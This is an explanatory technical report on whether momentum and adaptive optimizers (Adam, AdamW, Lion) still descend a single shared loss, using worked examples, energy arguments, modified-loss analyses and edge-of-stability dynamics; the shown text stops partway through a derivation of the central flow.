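# Do momentum and adaptive optimizers still follow one shared loss gradient?

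## What does it mean for all of a network's parameters to follow one loss gradient?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the outputs good. An optimizer is the rule for this search. At each step, it computes a change to each parameter, called the update, and applies it. The simplest optimizer is gradient descent, which the textbook appendix *Optimization Methods* traces to Cauchy in 1847. Gradient descent moves every parameter down the slope of one function, the loss.

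Commonly used optimizers start from the same slopes as plain gradient descent but adjust them before updating the parameters. Momentum blends in slopes from earlier steps, Adam gives each parameter its own step size, and Muon combines slopes across a whole matrix of parameters. As a result, some parameters can move in the direction that would raise the loss, judging by their current slopes. Plain gradient descent guarantees less than it seems to, and whether these adjustments ever let one part of a network grow while the network as a whole gets worse depends first on what it does guarantee.

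### One loss, and one slope for each parameter

The loss is a single number, low when the outputs are good. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write it as an average over the $n$ examples in the training data:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of all the parameters and $f_i(w)$ is the error on example $i$. There is only one $L$, however many parameters the network has.

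Each parameter has a slope: the rate at which $L$ changes when that parameter rises slightly and all the others stay put. A positive slope means that raising the parameter raises the loss. The gradient, $\nabla L$, is the list of all these slopes, and gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

The multiplier $\eta$ is the learning rate. The negative gradient is the direction in which a very short step of fixed length lowers the loss most.

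Computing the exact gradient requires going through every training example. In practice, training estimates the gradient at each step from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. Bottou and colleagues illustrate why this is efficient with a data set made of ten copies of a smaller one. Computing the exact gradient on the larger set would take ten times as much work and provide no more information.

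Now suppose that one step takes the loss from 1.85 to 1.84, an example from Zhou, Liu and Lan (2019), in *Introducing LCA*. Which parameters deserve the credit for the 0.01? If the changes are small, the change in loss is close to a sum with one term per parameter. Writing $g_i$ for the slope of parameter $i$ and $\Delta w_i$ for its change,

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\Delta w_i$$

Each term is that parameter's loss contribution for the step, negative if the parameter's change lowered the loss and positive if it raised it. In plain gradient descent with the exact gradient, $\Delta w_i = -\eta g_i$, so each term equals $-\eta g_i^2$. Every parameter therefore contributes a decrease in the loss, or nothing if its slope is zero.

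For example, suppose a network with two parameters outputs $a + b$, the right answer is 3, and the loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-3)^2$. Training starts at $a = b = 0$, where the loss is 4.5 and its slope with respect to each parameter is −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, both parameters rise by 0.3. Multiplying each slope by the change in its parameter gives −0.9, so the predicted fall in loss is 1.8. The loss actually falls by 1.62, to 2.88.

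The shortfall comes from curvature, since the slopes flatten while the parameters move. In real networks it can be very large. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), who introduced this accounting in *LCA*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with mini-batches and no momentum. Summed over training, the simple formula was off by more than forty times the true fall in loss. They cut the error to about 0.3% by averaging the slopes at the start, middle and end of each step with weights 1, 4 and 1. With this correction, the contributions in the two-parameter example are −0.81 each and add up exactly to the change in loss.

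### Why no part should be able to gain by harming the whole

Under gradient descent, a component of a network grows only when its growth lowers the loss that all components share. The component can be a single weight, a layer or a circuit (a group of parameters that together carry out some computation). If its growth would raise the loss, the slope is positive in the direction of growth, and gradient descent shrinks the component. The update has no separate term for how large the component already is, how long it has existed or how much it grew before.

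The question comes from biology. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes stretches of DNA that promote their own transmission even when the organism suffers, although an organism's genes, like a network's parameters, seem to share one fate. Meiotic drivers, a class of these elements that bias their own inheritance, are more common than biologists used to think, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*.

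The argument for networks is sound, but it applies to very small steps along an exact gradient. Real training takes steps of finite size along estimated gradients, so the loss can go up, sometimes for reasons unrelated to momentum or scaling.

### Four ways for the loss to rise

The clearest case is an update that points uphill. Suppose the two-parameter network has overshot slightly, to $a + b = 3.5$, so that both slopes are now +0.5. An optimizer that still uses an average of earlier, negative slopes will increase both parameters further. Each parameter makes an uphill move, a change with the same sign as its slope, and the loss rises however short the step is. Gradient descent with the exact gradient cannot make an uphill move.

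An update can also point downhill and be too long. Adding the effect of curvature to the estimate gives a bound for a gradient descent step:

$$\Delta L \lesssim -\eta\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2\left(1 - \frac{\eta\,\lambda_{\max}}{2}\right)$$

where $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. As long as the learning rate is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the bound guarantees a fall. Above that value a step can cross the valley and land higher on the other side.

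Starting again from $a = b = 0$, a learning rate of 1.2 increases each parameter by 3.6. If only one parameter moved, the loss would drop from 4.5 to 0.18. But when both move, the output overshoots to 7.2 and the loss rises to 8.82. This happens because the slope for each parameter is calculated with the other held fixed. Under the repaired accounting, each parameter has a loss contribution of +2.16, so a positive loss contribution doesn't prove that the optimizer departed from plain gradient descent.

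Large networks routinely reach this limit. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained an image classifier by plain gradient descent, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01, which made the critical curvature 200. The curvature rose gradually and reached 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, more widely each time, and the loss rose. Training did not diverge, because wide oscillations push the parameters toward regions of lower curvature. The curvature fell below 200, the oscillations shrank, and the cycle began again. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) had named this regime the edge of stability. In it, the loss rises and falls over short periods but decreases over long ones.

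The edge of stability also appears in language models, though not always. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a generalized version of it in models of up to 787 million parameters, trained with mini-batches and AdamW, a variant of Adam. In one run, they simulated training on a local approximation of the loss, after compensating for directions in which the loss curves downward. The simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. The regime was common, but it disappeared once the learning rate became small enough or the mini-batches fell below a certain size.

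A mini-batch can also misrepresent the data. Suppose one parameter $w$ has three training examples that pull it toward 0, 0 and 6, each with loss $\tfrac12(w - \text{target})^2$. The average loss is lowest at $w = 2$. At $w = 1$ the three slopes are +1, +1 and −5, which average −1, so $w$ should increase. But a mini-batch of one example gives the wrong direction two times out of three. With a learning rate of 0.1, an example at 0 moves $w$ down to 0.9 and raises the average loss from 4.5 to about 4.6. The example at 6 moves $w$ up to 1.5 and lowers the average loss to about 4.1. Averaged over the three equally likely draws, the loss still falls, because the less frequent upward step is five times as long.

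This is why *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) says that stochastic gradient descent, the mini-batch version of the rule, is not strictly a descent method. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many draws equals the true gradient.

That average can go wrong when an optimizer normalizes the slopes, which means dividing each one by some measure of its own size. In sign descent, an extreme case, every parameter moves by the same fixed amount and only the sign of its slope matters. With exact gradients this is harmless, since a parameter that moves against the sign of its slope still moves downhill. But in the three-example case at $w = 1$, two draws in three push $w$ down and one pushes it up by the same distance, so on average $w$ moves away from the best value. Plain gradient descent avoids this because its upward step is long enough to outweigh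 the more frequent downward steps. Neither noise nor normalization alone would cause the drift here. Adam normalizes using a running average of past squared slopes instead of the current slope alone, so this example doesn't show how much of the bias Adam has.

Steps that are too long and unrepresentative mini-batches can raise the loss in plain gradient descent too. Until both are ruled out, a rise in the loss under Adam is weak evidence against momentum or scaling. One check is to repeat the step at a small fraction of its length and measure the loss on all the data. If the loss now falls, the original step was too long. If it still rises, the update pointed uphill, and the cause could be an unrepresentative mini-batch, old gradients in the momentum average, or scaling.

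### Two meanings of "gain"

One component can contribute more and others less without increasing the network's loss. Suppose $a$ has a learning rate of 0.4 and $b$ has a learning rate of 0.1. Both start at zero, and the loss always has the same slope with respect to each, so $a$ moves four times as far as $b$ and training ends at $a = 2.4$ and $b = 0.6$. With equal learning rates, both would have ended at 1.5, and the loss is zero in either case.

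Much of the discussion of competition inside networks is about shares of this kind. For example, *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) models neurons, filters and attention heads as populations under selection. Components whose fitness stays low lose influence until an engineer can remove them. Such a model can describe how the work is divided without implying that any component harms the network.

A stronger condition is gain at the network's expense, where a component grows or persists even though the loss would be lower if it did not. For example, a third parameter $c$ might have no effect except to add $\tfrac12c^2$ to the loss. If $c$ grew from 0 to 1, the loss would rise by 0.5. Gradient descent with small steps shrinks $c$ at every step, so sustained growth would need another cause.

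A wasteful component can persist under plain gradient descent too. The lowest possible loss is usually out of reach for any optimizer, and gradient descent can settle in a local minimum. A wasteful component may survive there because every small change to it increases the loss, even though a large rearrangement of the network would make it unnecessary. To blame momentum or scaling for the component, one would have to show that plain gradient descent would have removed it from the same starting point.

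### Four tests for an optimizer

The guarantee of plain gradient descent breaks up into four separate questions, and an optimizer can pass some while failing others.

1. Does the update point downhill? Multiply each parameter's slope by its change and add up the products. A negative total means that a short enough step lowers the loss, even if some of the individual products are positive. With mini-batches, the fair version of the test uses the average update over many draws.

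2. Does some single function fall along the path? It need not be the loss. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction climbs the far side again and again, and its height goes up and down, but its total energy never rises. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. If one exists, uphill moves can be part of an orderly descent.

3. Does training come to rest where the loss is lowest, at least nearby? Mini-batch training at a fixed learning rate never quite rests. At $w = 2$ in the example above, the three slopes are +2, +2 and −4, so every draw knocks the parameter off the best value. What matters is the point around which it hovers. Plain gradient descent hovers around 2, while sign descent drifts to 0, the point with the smallest average distance to the three targets. That average distance is its effective loss, the function it behaves as if it were lowering. Sign descent therefore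 passes the test of a single falling function, on average, and fails this one.

4. Can a component's growth be driven, lastingly, by anything other than the slope of the shared loss? In plain gradient descent it cannot, because the update is the slope times a constant. "Lastingly" excludes the case of a parameter that coasts uphill for a few steps on old slopes before the current ones turn it back. A component that kept growing against the average slope, step after step, because of its own size or history would be the nearest thing in a network to a selfish gene.

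## Why does momentum sometimes move parameters uphill?

Momentum moves a parameter uphill when the accumulated slopes from earlier steps outweigh the current slope. For very small steps along exact gradients, a parameter can raise the loss by no more than its own earlier movement lowered it.

### How old slopes stay in the update

Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, introduced the rule now known as heavy-ball momentum. The optimizer stores a velocity $v$ for each parameter. At every step it multiplies the velocity by a constant $\beta$, the momentum setting, subtracts the learning rate times the current slope, and moves the parameter by the result:

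$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + v_{t+1}$$

Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives plain gradient descent. A common setting is 0.9.

If the velocity starts at zero, substituting the formula into itself repeatedly turns the velocity into a sum of past gradients:

$$v_{t+1} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w_t) + \beta\,\nabla L(w_{t-1}) + \beta^2\,\nabla L(w_{t-2}) + \dots\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they add up to $1/(1-\beta) = 10$. On a constant slope, momentum therefore eventually moves a parameter ten times as far per step as plain gradient descent with the same learning rate. Some papers, such as *Adaptive Memory Momentum via a Model-Based Framework for Deep Learning Optimization* (2025), multiply each new gradient by $1-\beta$, which turns the sum into an average and removes the factor of ten.

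The lag is the average age of these gradients, counting each in proportion to its weight:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\sum_k k\,\beta^k}{\sum_k \beta^k} = \frac{\beta/(1-\beta)^2}{1/(1-\beta)} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the lag is 9 steps, which is also the figure Lan and colleagues use. With 0.99, it is 99 steps. The newest gradient still has the largest weight, and at 0.9 the seven newest gradients have just over half of the total weight.

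In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a variant that computes the slope a little further ahead, at the point to which the old velocity is about to carry the parameters:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t + \beta v_t)$$

Nesterov momentum measures the gradient at the point the velocity is about to carry the parameters to, so if that step would go too far, the gradient already pushes back. *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (Sutskever, Martens and colleagues, 2013) attributes the method's greater stability to this earlier correction. Software libraries often use a rearranged form, which *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) writes as a weighted sum of gradients. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 1.9 and the older ones have weights of 0.81, 0.729 and so on. The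 weights still total 10, but the average lag falls from 9 steps to 8.1.

### A parameter that overshoots

Suppose a single parameter $x$ has loss $\tfrac12x^2$, so the slope of the loss is $x$. The parameter starts at 1 with zero velocity and is updated by heavy-ball momentum with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.9$.

| Step | Slope before the step | Change in $x$ | $x$ after the step | Loss after the step |
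|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.100 | 0.900 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.900 | −0.180 | 0.720 | 0.259 |
| 3 | 0.720 | −0.234 | 0.486 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.486 | −0.259 | 0.227 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.227 | −0.256 | −0.029 | 0.000 |
| 6 | −0.029 | −0.227 | −0.257 | 0.033 |
| 7 | −0.257 | −0.179 | −0.436 | 0.095 |
| 8 | −0.436 | −0.118 | −0.553 | 0.153 |
| 9 | −0.553 | −0.050 | −0.604 | 0.182 |
| 10 | −0.604 | +0.015 | −0.589 | 0.173 |

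After step 5, $x$ is slightly below zero, so a downhill step would increase it. But its velocity is −0.256, which shrinks to −0.230 when multiplied by 0.9. The current slope adds only +0.003, so $x$ falls by another 0.227. Steps 6 to 9 all move uphill. The opposing slope grows as $x$ moves away from zero, and at step 10 it outweighs the remaining velocity. By then the loss has risen from almost zero to 0.18, still well below its starting value of 0.5.

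*Why Momentum Really Works* compares such a parameter to a weight on a spring. With strong friction the weight creeps back to its resting position, and with weak friction it swings past. On a simple bowl with curvature $\lambda$, the parameter swings past the minimum when $\beta$ exceeds $(1-\sqrt{\eta\lambda})^2$. That threshold is about 0.47 in this example, well below the 0.9 used here. Nesterov's variant reduces the overshoot. Sutskever and colleagues prove that on a bowl it acts like heavy-ball momentum with $\beta$ reduced to $\beta(1-\eta\lambda)$, which is 0.81 in this example. The parameter then turns back at −0.355, where the loss is 0.063.

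A lower momentum setting would prevent the overshoot, but the same $\beta$ applies to every parameter. Suppose a second parameter $y$ also starts at 1, in a much shallower valley with a curvature of 0.01. After 100 steps, plain gradient descent has moved $y$ only to 0.90, while momentum has moved it to 0.37. $y$ does not overshoot, because $\beta$ is below the boundary for $y$, which is about 0.94. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also notes that momentum speeds up the shallow directions, but the steep ones can still swing because no single setting suits every curvature.

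Momentum can greatly speed up training in real networks. Sutskever and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, for 750,000 updates. On images of faces, the squared error on the training data was 36.4 without momentum, 8.3 with the best heavy-ball setting and 7.7 with the best Nesterov setting. In the Nesterov run, lowering the momentum to 0.9 for just the last 1,000 updates cut the error from 10.8 to 7.7, so much of the remaining error was quick to remove once the velocity decayed faster. But the final errors were worse when they lowered the momentum early, as soon as progress seemed to slow.

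On simpler problems, the uphill moves are often wasted. O'Donoghue and Candès (2012), in *Adaptive Restart for Accelerated Gradient Schemes*, found regular ripples in the loss under Nesterov's method whenever the momentum exceeded a critical value. They reset the velocity to zero whenever the latest move pointed uphill overall, which recovered the best possible convergence rate on bowl-shaped losses without knowing the smallest curvature in advance. In the example above, a reset after step 5 would leave $x$ at −0.029 with no velocity to carry it further.

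### Why the loss can rise while the energy falls

The heavy-ball rule can be rearranged to show how the velocity changes from one step to the next:

$$v_{t+1} - v_t = -(1-\beta)\,v_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

The first term on the right is friction, which removes a tenth of the velocity per step when $\beta$ is 0.9. The second is the push from the current slope. If each step counts as $\eta/(1-\beta)$ units of time and the steps are small, the rule approximates the motion of a ball rolling over the loss surface:

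$$m\,\ddot w + \dot w + \nabla L(w) = 0, \qquad m = \frac{\eta}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

Here $\dot w$ is the ball's velocity, $\ddot w$ its acceleration and $m$ its mass. The ball has potential energy, which is the loss, and kinetic energy, which depends on its speed. *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) gives the total and its rate of change:

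$$E = L(w) + \frac{m}{2}\lVert\dot w\rVert^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \dot w\cdot\left(\nabla L + m\,\ddot w\right) = -\lVert\dot w\rVert^2$$

The last step uses the equation of motion, which makes the bracket equal to $-\dot w$. Friction drains energy whenever the ball moves, so the total energy never rises and is therefore a Lyapunov function. The loss alone can rise, as long as the kinetic energy falls by more. If the ball starts from rest, its initial energy is just the loss, so the loss can never exceed its starting value.

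A similar result holds for actual steps. Danilova, Kulakova and Polyak (2018), in *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method*, prove that the quantity

$$L(w_t) + \frac{1-\eta\lambda_{\max}}{2\eta}\,\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

never rises if $\eta\lambda_{\max}$ is below 1 and $\beta$ is at most $\sqrt{1-\eta\lambda_{\max}}$. The loss doesn't need to be bowl-shaped, so the result allows for the hills and separate valleys of a neural network's loss. In the worked example, the quantity starts at 0.5 and falls by exactly 10% at each step. After step 5 it is 0.295, almost all of it kinetic. After step 9 it is 0.194, of which the loss makes up 0.182.

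The conditions are strict, however. At a momentum of 0.9, $\eta\lambda_{\max}$ must not exceed 0.19, but on a bowl the method converges for values up to 3.8. Between those limits the loss can rise far above its starting value. Danilova and colleagues analyze a bowl whose steepest direction is 10,000 times as curved as its shallowest, using the settings that converge fastest in the long run. If the parameters start from rest in the steepest direction, their distance from the minimum first grows at least 18-fold, which multiplies the loss by more than 300. Each of these steps points downhill but is too long, because the learning rate is nearly twice the limit for plain gradient descent. The method can use such a high learning rate only because it has momentum.

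With a very small learning rate, the uphill moves can disappear. Kovachki and Stuart (2019), in *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods*, prove that if $\beta$ stays fixed while the learning rate shrinks toward zero, both heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum follow the path of plain gradient descent, sped up by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$. By the formula for the mass, a smaller learning rate makes the ball lighter, until friction stops it almost at once. In the worked example, $x$ no longer overshoots once the learning rate is below about 0.0026. Kovachki and Stuart also quote Rumelhart and colleagues, who in 1986 may have been the first to use heavy-ball momentum in neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues had reached the same solutions without momentum by using a smaller learning rate.

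This seems to contradict *Cautious Optimizers* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which states that momentum can raise the loss even when the steps are infinitely small. But that result is for a ball whose mass stays fixed, which requires $\beta$ to approach 1 as the learning rate shrinks. When $\beta$ is held fixed and the learning rate is small but practical, momentum can also be described as plain gradient descent on a slightly changed loss.

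### A budget for each parameter

The energy result covers the network as a whole, so by itself it would allow one parameter to move uphill using energy that other parameters released while moving downhill. The same calculation for a single parameter rules this out. The derivation is this report's own.

Friction and mass act on each parameter separately, so parameter $i$ has its own equation of motion, $m\,\ddot w_i + \dot w_i + g_i = 0$. The other parameters affect it only by changing its slope $g_i$. Multiplying the equation by the parameter's velocity and rearranging gives

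$$g_i\,\dot w_i = -\dot w_i^2 - \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{m}{2}\,\dot w_i^2\right)$$

The left side is the rate at which this parameter's movement changes the loss. Adding it up from the start, when the parameter is at rest, to any later time $T$ gives its loss contribution:

$$C_i(T) = \int_0^T g_i\,\dot w_i\,dt = -\int_0^T \dot w_i^2\,dt - \frac{m}{2}\,\dot w_i(T)^2 \le 0$$

Neither term on the right can be positive, so the parameter's cumulative loss contribution is always zero or negative, however the other parameters have moved. The parameter can move uphill only by using kinetic energy it gained while moving downhill on the same loss, and friction removes some of that energy. In the worked example, $x$ lowers the loss by almost 0.5 and then raises it by 0.18. The result also holds for a layer, a circuit or any other component, because a component's contribution is the sum of its parameters'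 contributions.

The budget rests on four assumptions, and ordinary training can break each of them.

- **Exact gradients.** If mini-batches add an error $e_i$ to the slope, the loss contribution gains a term $-\int e_i\,\dot w_i\,dt$. This term tends to be positive, because the errors help to drive the velocity.

- **Tiny steps.** In the bowl of Danilova and colleagues, movement in a single direction raises the loss more than 300-fold, so its contribution is positive. The cause is the change in slope within each step. If the accounting uses only the slope at the start of each step, the contribution stays zero or negative at any step length: $g_i$ times the change equals $(\beta v_t - v_{t+1})\,v_{t+1}/\eta$ for that parameter, and these terms cannot add up to more than zero from a standing start.

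- **Fixed friction and mass.** Suppose the learning rate in the worked example drops from 0.1 to 0.01 right after step 5, while the velocity stays the same. The slopes can now slow $x$ only a tenth as strongly. It coasts to −1.29, where the loss is 0.83, well above the starting value of 0.5. Some software stores the velocity without the learning rate in it, and there the same cut would shorten the next step instead.

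- **A start from rest.** An initial velocity adds $\tfrac{m}{2}\dot w_i(0)^2$ to what the parameter can spend on climbing.

The budget can fail in practice. In an image classifier trained with mini-batches and a momentum of 0.9, Lan and colleagues measured positive totals for the first and last layers. The last layer's total depended on its lag. But according to the derivation, lag alone could not make a total positive, so noise or step length must have contributed.

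The budget compares the loss before and after a component's own movement. Even where it holds, it does not prove that the component is worth having, because it does not show what the loss would have been if other components had done the same work.

### How long a useless component can keep growing

Lag can keep a component growing for a while after growth has stopped helping. Suppose the slope with respect to a component's size has been −1 for a long time, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. The component grows by 1 unit per step. Then another part of the network takes over its function, and the slope becomes zero. The component still grows by 0.9 units, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 9 more units, which is its last speed (1 unit per step) times the lag (9 steps).

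The component stops growing sooner if further growth raises the loss. With a slope of +1, it grows for six more steps and adds 2.4 units before it begins to shrink. By the fourteenth step, it is smaller than it was when the slope changed. With a milder slope of +0.2, it grows for about 17 steps and adds 5.6 units, but this raises the loss by only about 1.1, compared with 2.4 for the steeper slope.

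These figures don't depend on the component's size or, once the velocity has settled, on how long the component had been growing. Each past slope loses a tenth of its weight at every step, so a hundred steps on the same slope would give the component about the same velocity as thousands.

Momentum doesn't add new stopping points for such a component either. Parameters stay still only if their velocity and slopes are both zero, and plain gradient descent also stops where the slopes are zero. But momentum can carry the parameters over a low ridge into a different valley, so the two methods may end at different points from the same start.

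## When short-term ups and downs are averaged out, is one loss still being lowered?

With exact gradients, the stated loss falls steadily along the smoothed path of plain gradient descent. With momentum, an energy combining the loss and the remaining velocity falls steadily instead. For RMSProp (Adam without momentum) and Adam, a single steadily falling function appears only in special cases, although the updates to all parameters still depend on the slopes and curvature of the same loss.

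### Momentum as plain descent on a changed loss

Momentum uses slopes from positions that the parameters have already left. Cattaneo and Shigida remove this dependence by expressing each past position in terms of the current one. If the learning rate is small, the parameters have recently moved by about $\eta/(1-\beta)$ times the gradient at each step, so $k$ steps ago they were near

$$w_{t-k} \approx w_t + \frac{k\,\eta}{1-\beta}\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

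The gradient at that earlier point differs from the current one because the loss is curved. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix that records how much each slope changes when each parameter moves. Then

$$\nabla L(w_{t-k}) \approx \nabla L(w_t) + \frac{k\,\eta}{1-\beta}\,H\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Momentum gives this gradient a weight of $\beta^k$. Adding up all the past gradients with their weights gives an update that depends only on the current position:

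$$w_{t+1} \approx w_t - \frac{\eta}{1-\beta}\left[\nabla L + \frac{\eta\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\,H\,\nabla L\right]$$

Because $H\nabla L$ is half the gradient of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, the whole bracket is the gradient of one function:

$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)^2}\,\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2$$

Momentum behaves like plain gradient descent that uses a larger learning rate and lowers the original loss plus a penalty for steepness. At $\beta = 0.9$, the learning rate is ten times as large and the penalty is $45\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient.

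For the single parameter with loss $\tfrac12x^2$ and a learning rate of 0.001, the changed loss is $0.545x^2$. Plain descent at ten times the learning rate shrinks $x$ by 1.00% per step on the original loss and by 1.09% on the changed loss. Momentum settles at 1.11% per step, so the changed loss accounts for most of the difference between momentum and plain descent on the original loss.

A move can be uphill on the original loss but downhill on the changed one. Suppose that, with the same settings, parameters $a$ and $b$ have slopes of +0.01 and +1, and that the slope of $a$ rises by 1 for each unit that $b$ falls. Momentum lowers $b$ by about 0.01 per step, so the slope of $a$ was about −0.08 nine steps ago. Momentum's running average of the slope of $a$ is also about −0.08, so $a$ keeps rising even though its current slope is positive. On the changed loss, the slope of $a$ is about −0.08,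 so raising $a$ is a downhill move.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero and positive everywhere else, so every minimum of the original loss is still a minimum of the changed loss, with the same value.

Plain gradient descent has a weaker version of the same effect. The smooth curve that approximates its separate steps descends $L + \tfrac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. With a momentum of 0.9, the coefficient of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ rises from $\tfrac{\eta}{4}$ to $47.5\eta$, with $45\eta$ coming from memory and $2.5\eta$ from the length of the steps.

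Cattaneo and Shigida prove that, over a fixed stretch of training, the error of their memoryless rule shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The proof requires a smooth loss and memory that fades exponentially. The rule can fail badly at large learning rates. In the earlier overshoot example, with a learning rate of 0.1, descent on the changed loss would move $x$ from 1 to −9 in one step, whereas momentum itself converges.

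Averaged over random orderings of the data, mini-batches add another term to the changed loss. At $\beta = 0.9$, this term is about $2.4\eta$ times the mean squared difference between a mini-batch's gradient and the full gradient. It can be nonzero at a minimum of $L$, so it can move the resting point slightly toward places where the mini-batch gradients differ less. The changed loss is still one function shared by all parameters.

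### Memory in AdamW and Lion

AdamW divides an average of past slopes by the square root of an average of past squared slopes. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first average has a lag of 9 steps and the second a lag of 999. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. Leaving this shrinkage aside, and letting the small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero shrink to nothing, Cattaneo and Shigida obtain

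$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial_i \tilde L}{|\partial_i L|}, \qquad \tilde L = L + \eta\left(\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right)\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1$$

where $\partial_i$ denotes the slope for parameter $i$ and $\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The bracket is 9 − 999 = −990, so AdamW's memory lowers the changed loss in steep places and reverses the effect of ordinary momentum. As parameters move toward flatter ground, their old slopes are larger than their current ones. In the numerator, the larger slopes lengthen the step, but in the denominator they shorten it, and the denominator's memory is far longer.

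In this limit there is one changed loss, but the update is not its gradient, because each parameter's part of the gradient is divided by its own number. A small enough step still moves every parameter downhill on that loss.

In real runs $\varepsilon$ is positive, and even the single changed loss breaks up. The coefficient of the memory correction then differs between parameters. With $g_i$ for the slope of parameter $i$, it is

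$$\eta\left(9 - 999 + 999\,\frac{\varepsilon}{g_i^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

This is close to $-990\eta$ for slopes much larger than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and close to $+9\eta$ for slopes much smaller. Two parameters in the same network can therefore have corrections of opposite sign, and the corrected slopes are in general not the slopes of any single function.

These coefficients are also large enough to call for caution. At a learning rate of 0.001, the correction to the loss is about −0.99 times the sum of all absolute slopes. The approximation needs slopes that change little over roughly a thousand steps, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

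Lion, an optimizer discovered by automated search, moves each parameter by the sign of a blend of current and past slopes. Replacing old slopes with slightly different current ones rarely changes that sign, so the memory correction almost vanishes and Lion behaves like sign descent on the original loss. Cattaneo and Shigida suggest that this may partly explain why networks trained with Lion often do better on new data than those trained with AdamW, though they note that the evidence linking flat regions to good performance on new data is mixed. The correction remains where a slope passes through zero, which is where lag sends a parameter uphill.

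### Why the bouncing does not grow forever

All of these approximations assume a fairly smooth path, but large networks often do not follow one. Cohen and colleagues found that the gradient penalty that comes from finite steps slightly improved predictions for plain gradient descent before training reached the edge of stability, but failed once it did.

At the edge of stability, the largest curvature, called the sharpness $S$, hovers around $2/\eta$. Each step multiplies the displacement along the sharpest direction by $1-\eta S$. When $S$ is slightly above $2/\eta$, this factor is slightly below −1, so the parameters jump from one side of a valley to the other and land a little higher each time.

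A loss with two parameters shows what stops the growth:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\,y\,x^2 - 0.01\,y$$

This is a valley along the line $x = 0$. Its floor descends as $y$ increases, but its walls get steeper because the curvature across the valley is $y$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critical curvature is 20.

The slope with respect to $y$ is $\tfrac12x^2 - 0.01$. While $x$ is near zero, $y$ rises by 0.001 per step. After $y$ passes 20, $x$ bounces more and more widely. Once $|x|$ exceeds about 0.14, the slope is positive and $y$ starts to fall. When $y$ drops below 20, the bouncing shrinks and the cycle repeats. On average, $y$ stays near 20 and $x^2$ near 0.02.

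Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies a similar loss with two extra terms. One makes the cycles gradually die down, as they do in neural networks. The other gives $x$ a constant push, because the bouncing would never start if $x$ were exactly zero. In real runs, rounding errors help provide this push. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, found that rounding errors of around $10^{-8}$ kept a slight oscillation going, so the bouncing grew sooner than predicted by their equations, which left those errors out.

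### A smooth path down the middle

Cohen and colleagues describe the averaged path with a differential equation that they call a central flow. They write the actual position as $\bar w + xu$, where $\bar w$ is the average position, $u$ is the sharpest direction and $x$ is the current displacement along it. The gradient at the actual position is then approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

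The second term causes the bouncing, and it averages out because $x$ keeps changing sign. The third term does not average out, because $x^2$ is never negative. It pushes the parameters toward lower sharpness. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the average of $x^2$, the central flow is

$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle -\nabla L, \nabla S\rangle}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}$$

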